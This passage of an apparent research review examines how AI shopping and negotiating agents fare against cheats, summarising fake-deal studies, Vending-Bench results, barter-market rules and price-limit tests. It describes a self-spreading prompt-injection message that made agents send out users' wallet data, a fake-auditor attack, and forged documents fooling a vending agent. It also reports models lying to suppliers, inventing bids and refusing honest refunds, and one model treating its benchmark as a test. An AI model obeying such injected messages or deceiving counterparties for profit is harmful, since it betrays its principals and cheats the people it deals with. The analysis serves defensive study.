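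A simple remedy would be to make the agent wait for three offers before it pays. This would add some delay, but it should help both against fast, mediocre sellers and in an honest market. Unlike most hardening, it doesn't require the agent to suspect anyone.

### Christmas shopping

All the models in that experiment are more than a year old, but newer tests aren't reassuring. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine models. The models bought a clearly fake deal on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus never did.

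If the nine models shared the trips equally, each made 684, and the eight that bought the fake deal did so about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus never bought it, which would put its true purchase rate below about 0.4%, at least for fakes of that kind. This is strong evidence of robustness, but Claude Opus may have either recognised the fake or avoided it because it distrusts big discounts in general. Data on how often it buys genuine bargains would distinguish between these explanations.

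The fake-deal rate may also include ordinary mistakes. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that shopping agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on ordinary purchases. Visa tested agents without an attack and Manic tested them under one, but the tasks were different, so subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless. Repeating the same Christmas trips without the fake deal would show how often the agents bought the wrong thing anyway.

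Dishonest shops already reach people through chatbots. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a study by the firm Podqi, which asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops that impersonate real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. An agent that picks its sellers this way will meet cheats more often than their share of the market would suggest, which raises q in the break-even formula before bargaining starts.

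### A message that spreads

Agents in a market can also pass an attack on to each other. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded goods. An attacker sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. The message told the agent to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions.

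All six agents in the test group obeyed the message. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account reports six victims on a platform of that size.

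Even occasional refusals can sharply limit how far this kind of attack spreads. If each agent that obeys the message forwards it to one new agent, and agents refuse 5% of the time, an average of 19 agents will obey before one refuses. If they refuse 20% of the time, the average falls to four. Refusing one message in five gives an agent's own principal little protection, but it benefits everyone further down the chain. If each agent that obeys forwards the message to three others instead, the attack can keep spreading unless agents refuse more than two-thirds of the time.

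Microsoft Research saw a small fraction of agents adopt security habits that limited the spread of attacks. How those habits affected ordinary cooperation is a separate question. An agent that never forwards anything can't spread the relay game to others, but it also can't pass on a meeting invitation.

### Can the rules of the market help?

So far the agent has had to protect itself, but a market can instead limit what a dishonest trader can do, just as a price check limits what a persuasive seller can charge.

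*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight sets of rules in a barter market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. A one-for-one swap leaves each side 2 better off. A trader who receives an offer can accept it, reject it or defect, which means taking the goods and delivering nothing. The agents are told in their instructions that they have no obligation to cooperate.

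The simulation ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. These cheats are simple programs that always defect. The table shows honest traders' average total gain in the first 50 rounds and in the last 50.

| Market rule | How it works | No planted cheats | 16 planted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication only | Traders can talk and warn each other | 318 | 283 |
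| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the swap if the traders hand it over | 359 | 407 |
| Network rewiring | Traders see reputation scores and can cut ties | 339 | 336 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and suspends frequent cheats | 318 | 319 |
| Contracts | A trader who breaks a signed deal pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score that falls when a trader defects | 283 | 256 |
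| Court | A complaint costs 1, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 206 | 189 |
| Sanctions | A trader can spend 1 to take 3 away from another | 189 | 160 |

Over all 200 rounds, traders with mediation gained 1,556, 29% more than the 1,209 gained with communication alone. They were already 13% ahead before the planted cheats arrived. The ordinary agents could cheat each other in those early rounds, so this lead doesn't quite measure performance without cheating, but it gives no sign that mediation reduced traders' gains.

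Contracts show a clear trade-off. They lowered the traders' gains by 15% when there were no planted cheats and raised them by about 1% when 16 of the 34 agents were cheats. Nearly half the traders in a market would need to be dishonest before contracts like these increased gains. Agents were reluctant to sign, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. Governance seems to protect traders without lowering their gains, with no loss at the start and a 13% advantage at the end. Reputation, courts and sanctions did worse than no rules in both periods.

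Ng and Shen attribute the court's poor result to fees that deterred traders from using it. Fees can't be the full explanation, because a court that nobody uses should leave the market about where it was, and this one began 35% below that level. Perhaps the extra rules made the agents more suspicious or distracted them from trading.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers ran each condition only once. Their attacks on mediation suggest how much chance might matter. They replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and rewrote those agents' instructions six times to do more damage. The first version raised honest traders' gains by 14%, while the sixth and strongest cut them by 13.3%. Ng and Shen think the first version accidentally helped by adding more trade, but if two runs can differ by 14% through luck, the 13.3% drop could be luck too. Mediation's overall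 lead of 29% is about twice as large, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

The strongest attack worked largely by making honest traders suspect each other. The attackers cited a real trade from the public record and added a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also flooded traders with tempting offers they planned to break. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. A trader that is cheated loses the 1 it spent making the good, while a trader that refuses an honest swap misses out on a gain of 2. Dealing with a stranger is therefore worthwhile unless more than two-thirds of strangers are cheats, so an attacker can do more harm by spreading distrust than by stealing.

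Even under this attack, traders with mediation gained 1,350, more than the 1,209 that traders with communication alone gained against the simple cheats. Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust, but their definition of robustness requires a comparison with the unmediated market under the same attack, and they tested the new attackers only on the mediated market.

Rules that rely on traders' opinions of each other are open to a similar attack. On Microsoft's platform, agents voted posts and comments up or down, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools. Microsoft Research had an attacker persuade one agent to post a false warning about another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. An attacker could use the same method to turn a market that excludes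 low-scoring traders against its honest members.

Mediation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of a trader, but it only guarantees delivery. In Ng and Shen's market, every unit of a good is the same and the mediator charges nothing. In a market for used cars, where quality varies, a mediator would complete the trade even if the car was defective.

### Checking the right claim

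Verification can help with the remaining disputes, which are about facts. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a seller's agent that sets a price for each customer and a buyer's agent that decides whether to accept it. In this model, two honest agents can fail to trade even when they follow the same idea of fairness.

Suppose both principals think the buyer should keep 20% of a good's value. The seller's agent estimates the value from its data and charges 80% of that. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and refuses to pay more than 80% of it. Trade needs the first figure to be no higher than the second, so it fails whenever the seller's estimate exceeds the buyer's. In symbols, if the seller promises to leave the buyer a share η and the buyer demands a share σ, they trade only if

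(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate

A scaled-up version of one of Xie's numerical examples shows why verification can help. A good is worth $100 or $300 with equal probability. The seller's data identify the right value 78% of the time and the buyer's 72% of the time. Suppose both sets of data point to $300. The seller then estimates the good's value at $256 and asks $205. The buyer estimates it at $244 and will pay at most $195 on its own evidence. The deal fails even though both traders are honest and have favorable evidence about the good.

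The buyer changes its estimate of the good's value if the seller proves what its data showed, but not if the seller proves only that it applied its 20% rule correctly. After combining both sets of data, the buyer raises its estimate to $280 and its limit to $224, and the deal goes through at $205. If the buyer's data had pointed to $100, the same proof would have raised its limit only to $173, and the agents still wouldn't have traded.

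In a different dispute, the buyer might accept the seller's estimate but suspect that the seller's agent had quietly added a surcharge. The buyer then needs proof that the agent followed the rule. Verification restores trade only when it covers the claim in dispute. A clever buyer that knows the rule can sometimes do without verification by working backwards from the price to the seller's estimate. Xie's model allows for this case, in which paying to see the seller's data is a waste.

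In the model, the buyer pays for each inspection, the seller pays a fixed amount to make its claims provable, and a buyer that protects itself with a very strict limit loses money by rejecting good offers. A sensible buyer inspects only when the result could change its decision and the expected benefit exceeds the fee.

There is some evidence that such fees matter in practice. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University with eight language models in a simulated shop. Nobody was cheating the agents, but they found the lowest unit price less often when they had a vague instruction and faced an artificial cost for inspecting product details. An agent that has to pay for every check will skip some and then miss good deals as well as fraud.

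Xie also gives a case in which verification makes caution unnecessary. The buyer can demand 5% or 25% of the good's value, and the seller can restrain its prices or charge whatever earns most. If the seller can't prove that it will restrain its prices, it charges freely and the buyer demands 25%. If it can, it restrains them and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, for a good worth 1 or 3, so it would pay up to about 0.24 to make its promise provable. Verification therefore shifts the frontier between robustness and performance.

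In this example, however, the strict demand gains the buyer only 0.0048 against an unrestrained seller and loses it 0.0031 against a restrained one, so a small change in the assumed cost of being strict would make the buyer choose the same demand in both cases. Xie offers the example as proof that such a case can exist and doesn't claim it is typical.

Sellers may also provide the wrong amount of proof. A seller pays to prove its claims but doesn't receive what the buyer saves on inspections, so it may provide too little. It may provide too much if proof of its data helps it charge each customer more.

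Xie assumes that the proof is sound. Microsoft Research tested what happens when an attacker supplies it. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told an agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story. Many agents complied. One agent heard from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging and a summary of each conversation. A fixed rule against discussing private messages with strangers would have protected the agent without requiring it to verify the story.

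## Do trust and suspicion change what an agent earns over a long business simulation?

A mistake in a one-off sale costs an agent only what was at stake in that sale, but in a business that runs for a year, a mistake also reduces what the agent earns later. An agent that loses half its money to a fraud in the first week has less stock to sell in the second, and an agent that never learns to trust a good supplier pays extra on every order.

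The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. Some of the simulated suppliers cheat, so its scores reflect performance under attack. It doesn't measure how agents perform when all suppliers are honest. The original Vending-Bench had no adversarial suppliers, but the second version also changed the scoring and the agents' planning tools, so the difference between the two scores wouldn't show how much the cheating reduced agents' earnings.

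### One machine, one year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

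Other language models play the suppliers. Some quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can from the agent. Deliveries also run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds, so much of what looks like cheating is bad luck. A late delivery may come from a fraud or from an honest firm whose truck broke down, and the first email the agent gets could be the same in either case.

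An agent can't do well here by refusing everything. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that never buys any stock runs out of money after 250 days. Once it has missed the fee for more than ten days in a row, Andon Labs ends the run.

The table shows the average final balances of some of the leading models in mid-November 2026, with one older model for comparison. Eleven models finished above Claude Fable 5.2, and six of them are in the table.

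| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (12th) | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
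| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

Each figure averages only five or six runs, so the order of neighbouring models means little. GPT-5.6 Sol finished $9 behind Fable 5.2, but the leaderboard lists a margin of ±$1,338 for Sol's balance. The gap of almost $6,900 between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real, because it is more than three times the largest margin among the leaders that Andon Labs listed in September.

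All of these agents left a lot of money unearned. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short profile of the benchmark, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times Carbon's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure by assuming that a good player stocks the most profitable snack that early agents found, negotiates suppliers down to half price and uses the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. The calculation doesn't account for cheating suppliers. If the estimate is roughly right, the agents' largest losses come from ordinary buying and selling, and these could easily hide the effect of a change in robustness.

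### Paying first and asking later

The standard example of too much trust is GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that Andon Labs tested in late 2025. It did worse than similar models, and Andon Labs guessed that it trusted its surroundings and suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving the order details, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6. Claude Opus 5.5 later paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda and persuaded another to charge $1.00, although prices may differ from run to run.

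These are two different mistakes, and only the first is clearly about trust. GPT-5.1 could have asked for the order details and waited. Its inbox refreshed overnight, so the question would have delayed the order by about a day. An agent loses nothing from that delay if its machine still has stock, and only a day's profit if the machine is empty. At the rate GPT-6 Astra earned over its year, that is about $41, which is small compared with an order worth several hundred dollars. This check would have protected the agent against both fraud and honest bankruptcy, without the agent having to decide which one it was facing.

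The $2.40 soda may have had little to do with trust. A buyer can distrust a supplier completely and still overpay if it can't estimate the wholesale price. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did much better at the time, had a rough estimate of what a wholesaler would offer and kept searching or haggling until it got a reasonable price. It also spent an unusually large share of its money with friendly suppliers, whose prices were good from the start. Trusting these suppliers heavily worked well because Gemini was good at choosing them. Andon Labs noted a possible downside: suppliers who open with a higher price sometimes end up lower after bargaining.

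The same loss does more damage early in the simulation than late. If an agent prepays $250 to a supplier that vanishes, on day 3 it loses half of everything it owns and may need weeks to rebuild its stock. On day 300, with $10,000 in the bank, it loses 2.5% of its money and can reorder the next morning. A sensible agent would therefore be most careful with its first few orders and relax as its balance and its experience with suppliers grow, much as Roman and colleagues' players do with a new partner.

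Rivals can also abuse an agent's trust. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can write to each other, trade and form alliances, but each is scored on its own balance. In one contest GLM-5, a Chinese open model, used impersonation to get Claude to reveal its strategy. No money changed hands, so Claude's accounts would show no loss at the time. If GLM-5 later used what it had learned to undercut Claude's prices or buy from the same cheap suppliers, the accounts would show only weak sales.

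For the same reason, the difference between an agent's solo score and its Arena score is a poor measure of how much its rivals manipulated it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives both scores for three models:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

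Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its earnings, but it also had the lowest earnings to begin with. Agents running three machines in one place compete for the same customers and push each other's prices down, so all three would have earned less even if every message between them had been honest.

### Free snacks

The difficulties in Vending-Bench 2 are partly based on experience with real vending machines. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where AI agents decided what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

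The most famous was Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025. The stock was kept in a refrigerator, and people from Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee. Futurism's *Bot Business Owner* reports that employees used Slack to ask for everything from chocolate drinks to methamphetamine and broadswords. They also talked Claude into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a cube of tungsten. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soda that sells for about $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claude was too soft on the people who were taking advantage of it and too slow to accept a deal that would have made it about $85.

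In a later trial, *The Wall Street Journal* let a Claude agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. After one journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, the agent cut all its prices to zero. Colleagues persuaded it to buy a PlayStation 5 as a marketing expense and then give the console away. Andon Labs added a second agent to supervise the first, but a journalist deceived both with forged board documents. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

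The agent could have avoided most of these losses without judging anyone's honesty. A price check like the one in the $4–$8 sale would have prevented the free snacks, and a spending limit would have prevented the PlayStation purchase. The forged board documents were harder to guard against because a real board can order a shop to give away its stock, so the agent would have needed a way to check with the board directly.

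The two shops also had unusual customers, since people who work at an AI company or are writing a story about an AI vending machine have good reason to test what they can get away with. The share of adversaries in the break-even formula was far higher than it would be in an ordinary office. An agent cautious enough to make money in that newsroom might have annoyed the customers of a normal shop. Each demonstration used only one machine, and nobody ran a more suspicious agent for comparison.

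### An agent that thought it was being tested

The opposite case comes from November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short piece from a Chinese technology outlet, summarises a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the benchmark and remembered the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a setup and customer complaints for exam questions, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake.

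Fable 5.2 was often right to suspect that suppliers were fake, and the benchmark's public description says that suppliers may cheat or close and that customers may demand refunds at any time. But it ran the shop timidly. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things, and it finished 12th.

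Believing that an event is a test doesn't have to reduce an agent's earnings. If a supplier closes, the agent should find another, whether the closure is a trick by the experimenters or a normal business event. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives similar advice in a passage that cheema quotes, which says it is prudent to act "as if the consequences may be real". Recognising the test could even have helped. Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper that each product has a reference price, a basic level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales fall when the price rises. Knowing this should help an agent set better prices.

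The suspicion could hurt the agent only by changing what it did, most likely the size of its orders. Small orders limit how much a dishonest supplier can take. Suppose an agent needs stock that costs $1,000 as a single bulk order, or $1,400 as ten small orders of $140 each. This overstates the penalty for ordering small, because it attributes the whole 40% to order size when weak bargaining also contributed. If the supplier takes the money and disappears, the bulk buyer loses $1,000 and the cautious buyer loses $140. If the supplier is honest, the bulk buyer saves $400. On average, the bulk order is better unless the chance of being cheated is above about 32%.

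The chance might be that high with an unknown wholesaler who has just sent a suspiciously good offer, but it almost certainly isn't with one that has already delivered five times. Small first orders are good practice, but an agent that keeps its orders small all year loses money.

### Was it the suspicion?

According to 新智元, Andon Labs said that Fable 5.2's unwillingness to take risks was only part of the reason for its poor result. The $6,900 by which it trailed Gemini 4 Carbon therefore shouldn't all be attributed to suspicion.

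By a rough calculation, the high prices alone might explain about two-fifths of the gap to Carbon or all of it, depending on how much Fable 5.2 marked up its goods. Fable 5.2 started with $500, paid $730 in location fees over the year and ended with $9,628. Leaving aside refunds and other expenses, its sales must have brought in about $9,860 more than it spent on stock. If it sold its goods for twice what it paid, it spent about $9,860 on stock, and overpaying by 40% cost it roughly $2,800, about two-fifths of the gap. If its markup was only 40%, it would have spent almost $25,000 on stock, and overpaying would have cost it about $7,000, enough to account for the whole gap.

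The high prices probably mattered a lot, but they had at least two causes, small orders and weak bargaining. Suspicion may well explain the small orders. It is a weaker explanation for the bargaining, because a buyer who doubts everything a supplier says should also doubt that $2 is the lowest possible price. A model that thinks nobody real is on the other end might not bother to haggle, but it might also be bad at haggling. Nothing connects a poor memory with distrust.

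The other Claude models' results make it less convincing that suspicion was the main thing holding Fable 5.2 back. Fable 5.2 ended the year with 78% more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which made just $5,422. Opus 5.5 made $9,235, slightly less than Fable 5.2, while lying to its suppliers. Among Anthropic's four latest entrants in the table, only Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.2. If suspicion was Fable 5.2's main problem, something else must have held back Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it may well have partly held back Fable 5.2 too.

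This doesn't show that suspicion was harmless either, because comparing two generations of a model mixes together every change the developer made between them. Fable 5.2 might have reached $12,000 if it had kept its other improvements and been a little less suspicious. It is also unclear how suspicious Fable 5.2 is in general. peralice, who found that one line about testing sharply reduced the model's cheating, first called it "Very, Very Paranoid" in the post's title, but changed the title after a reader's comment, no longer sure that this was true.

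Andon Labs could test the explanation with two fairly simple experiments, each changing one thing. The first would rerun Fable 5.2 with a rule that it must order in wholesale quantities from any supplier that has delivered twice. If the balance rose to $14,000, the small orders were most of the problem. If it stayed near $10,000, the problem was the bargaining or the memory. The second would keep the agent the same and replace all the cheating suppliers with honest ones, without telling it. An overly trusting agent should earn much more after that change, while an overly suspicious one should gain little because it would keep placing small orders with suppliers who deserved large ones.

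### What else goes into the balance

The final balance also includes what the agent gains by deceiving people or other language models. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. By that strict standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers.

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought at those prices for months, when it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 a can for soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, which saved 35 cents a can.

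That saving raises the balance and so counts as good management, just as savings from finding a cheaper honest supplier would. The competitor might have agreed to $1.00 without the lie. In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, lies had no visible effect on the price.

Honest models can earn as much as dishonest ones in this simulation. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515 and never lied. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, and it lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The two results are close to a tie, since the difference is about the size of the margin of error on Astra's score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting a record of $11,182. Astra later beat that record by more than $4,000. However, nobody has shown what Sol would have made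 if it had told the truth.

In these deceptive exchanges, the evaluated agent is the adversary and the supplier is the victim. Andon Labs has pointed out that a perfect player could manipulate the suppliers into giving their goods away. A model that is only average at resisting manipulation could therefore top the leaderboard by being good at manipulating others.

Refunds have a similar problem. Opus 5.5 refuses refunds and Grok 4.7 turns most of them down. That protects an agent from dishonest complaints, but it also cheats customers who received a bad product. In a real office, those customers would stop buying or complain to the building's manager. In the simulation, the sales factors Andon Labs names don't include how the shop has treated its customers. If there is no hidden penalty, refusing every refund is the most profitable policy, and an agent that wrongly refuses honest customers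 scores higher than one that checks who is telling the truth.

The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. Provider fees for a simulated year are $810 with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. An agent that checks each supplier three times before it pays will use more tokens. A real owner would have to weigh that expense against the frauds the checks prevent, but the leaderboard doesn't include it.

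According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices on their products, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Finding a good supplier depends partly on resisting cheats, but also on patience and knowing what a can of soda should cost. To isolate the effect of robustness, one would have to go through the emails and payments and add up both the money the agent paid to cheating suppliers and the savings it missed by turning down good offers from honest ones.

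### The winner that sold nothing

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, AI agents use real money to start businesses they invent and try to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, and humans couldn't help. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

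All fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales, five businesses together | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, which Faisal attributes mostly to how little it did. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that did nothing would presumably have kept its $1,000 and beaten all three.

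Nobody tried to cheat these agents, so the ranking doesn't measure robustness. It does show how a profit score can favour an agent that holds back even when there is no attack to avoid. Fable 5.2, which was too cautious to place a large order in the simulation, made 11 of the 12 sales here and came second. One of its businesses, which sold same-day funeral programs, lost $503, half of its total loss. Without that business, its average loss would have been about $128, still worse than Astra's.

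The run's short length contributed to this. A new business pays for its website and first advertisements before it has any customers, and 77 hours is hardly enough time to earn that money back. Over a year, the businesses with some sales might have overtaken the ones with none, or they might have kept losing money on advertising. Three days of results are too few to tell. Vending-Bench 2 lasts long enough for early spending to pay off, and it charges a $2 daily fee even when an agent does nothing, so an idle agent would finish last or close to it.

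## Do methods that make negotiating agents harder to exploit lower their earnings?

Some methods make a negotiating agent both harder to exploit and more profitable. In the clearest case, researchers trained an open model using the money it made from its deals as the reward, and it earned more from both neutral and hostile sellers. Other methods protect the agent, but nobody has measured how they affect its earnings. One kind of training lowered a seller's earnings because it turned down so many deals that it lost more from missed sales than it gained from better prices.

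In these experiments, results against ordinary, self-interested counterparties stand in for benign performance.

### Rules written from past losses

The method that needs the fewest resources changes only the agent's prompt. In Wang and colleagues' version, which they call attack distillation, each agent reviewed its own worst episodes and wrote a short list of rules, which was then added to its prompt. In the three games where walking away pays zero, the agent reviewed only episodes in which it had lost money.

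The table shows each agent's average gain in the ultimatum game, where a deal creates a joint gain of 40. The first column is an upper limit, calculated from the ordinary opponent's earnings.

| Agent | Ordinary opponent, no rules | Optimised attacker, no rules | Same attacker, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | at most 19.8 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | at most 19.5 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | at most 18.8 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
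| Qwen3-32B | at most 19.0 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | at most 18.0 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | at most 18.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |

The rules turned a loss into a gain for all six agents. But GPT-5.2, which did best, got only 23% of the joint gain, and MiniMax-M2.5 got 4%. Against an ordinary opponent, the agents had been getting nearly half.

The hardened agents might have earned so little because they walked away more often or because they accepted poor terms. Wang and colleagues don't report agreement rates after hardening, but their confidence intervals mostly show which it was. Qwen3-32B must have earned exactly 5 in every game, because its interval has zero width. Every game therefore ended in a deal that gave the agent 35 units and the attacker 65.

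The other agents' results varied, but not enough for many of their games to have ended without a deal, because a failed negotiation pays zero and many zeros would have widened the intervals. If results have mean m and standard deviation s, at least m²/(m² + s²) of the games must have paid a nonzero amount. By this bound, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 closed at least 17 of their 20 games, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2 closed at least 12. Even if they closed only that many, their average deal was worth less than 12 units. Poor terms therefore explain most of the shortfall for four of the agents and at least about half of it for the other two.

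So the rules mainly stopped the agents from accepting deals that lose money. A price check in the software would have blocked those deals without the rules, raising every average to at least zero. Reaching zero accounts for nearly 18 of the 19.4 units MiniMax-M2.5 gained. The rules may also have improved bargaining within the limit, but that added at most 9.3 units, and less than 2 for MiniMax-M2.5.

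No one has yet measured how much the rules reduce the agent's earnings against the ordinary opponent, and the paper gives no figures for attackers that adapt to the rules. The reduction probably depends on the wording. A rule such as "work out your own gain before you accept" should not reduce earnings at all. A rule such as "ignore any message about how the marketplace works" would stop the forged notices, but it would also make the agent miss real ones.

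A prompt can also change how an agent talks without changing the deal it gets. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several issues at once and required some of them to state, before each offer, what they were conceding and what they wanted in return. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Opening offers largely determined the outcome. None of these agents faced an attacker, but the result is a reason to judge a hardening prompt by the agent's profits rather than by how sensible its messages sound.

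### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the software

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents keep to a price limit that exists only in their prompt. The agents make, accept and reject offers through tool calls, which are commands that a program carries out, so a price mentioned in a message is not binding. The prompt contains the agent's reservation value, a ban on loss-making deals and an instruction to calculate its gain before every decision.

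The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played buyer and seller against all five, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In a third of them, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right outcome was no deal.

When a profitable deal was possible, the models accepted a loss-making one less than 1% of the time. When none was possible, buyers almost always walked away, but as sellers, GPT-4.1 sold below its cost in 2.3% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9%. Against o3 as the buyer, these rates were 11.5% and 9.5%. Each model's average across the five buyers is exactly a fifth of its rate against o3, so neither can have sold at a loss to any of the other four.

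o3 had the same prompt as the others, with no instruction to cheat. GPT-4.1 broke its limit in 23 of 200 negotiations when o3 was included, but a tester who left o3 out would have concluded that GPT-4.1 never did.

Structured offers make it clear what an agent has agreed to, which matters for measurement and probably prevents some disputes, but they don't stop the agent from agreeing to something foolish. Wang and colleagues' agents also chose from a fixed set of actions, and the attacker persuaded them to choose the wrong ones. Bergemann and colleagues didn't compare their tool calls with free-form bargaining, so they can't tell how much protection the structure gives.

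A check in the software would have blocked all 23 of GPT-4.1's bad sales and none of its good ones. Like mediation in the simulated barter market, it doesn't require anyone to judge who is honest. Experimenters already apply such checks to the opposing agent. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the software intercepts any offer from the seller below its cost, so that the buyer can't profit from the seller's mistakes. In real use, the counterparty shouldn't be able to see that an acceptance was blocked, or it could find the agent's limit by trying one price after another.

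### Training on the profit from a deal

Prompts and price checks leave the underlying model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the model. It negotiates thousands of times, a program scores each result, and an algorithm makes the choices behind the better scores more likely. Developers often train chat models on human ratings of their answers, but *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* scores a buyer directly on the price it pays:

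score = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If both sides can gain from a deal, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus, from 0 to 1. If they can't, any deal means the buyer has overpaid, and the score is negative. Ending without a deal scores 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

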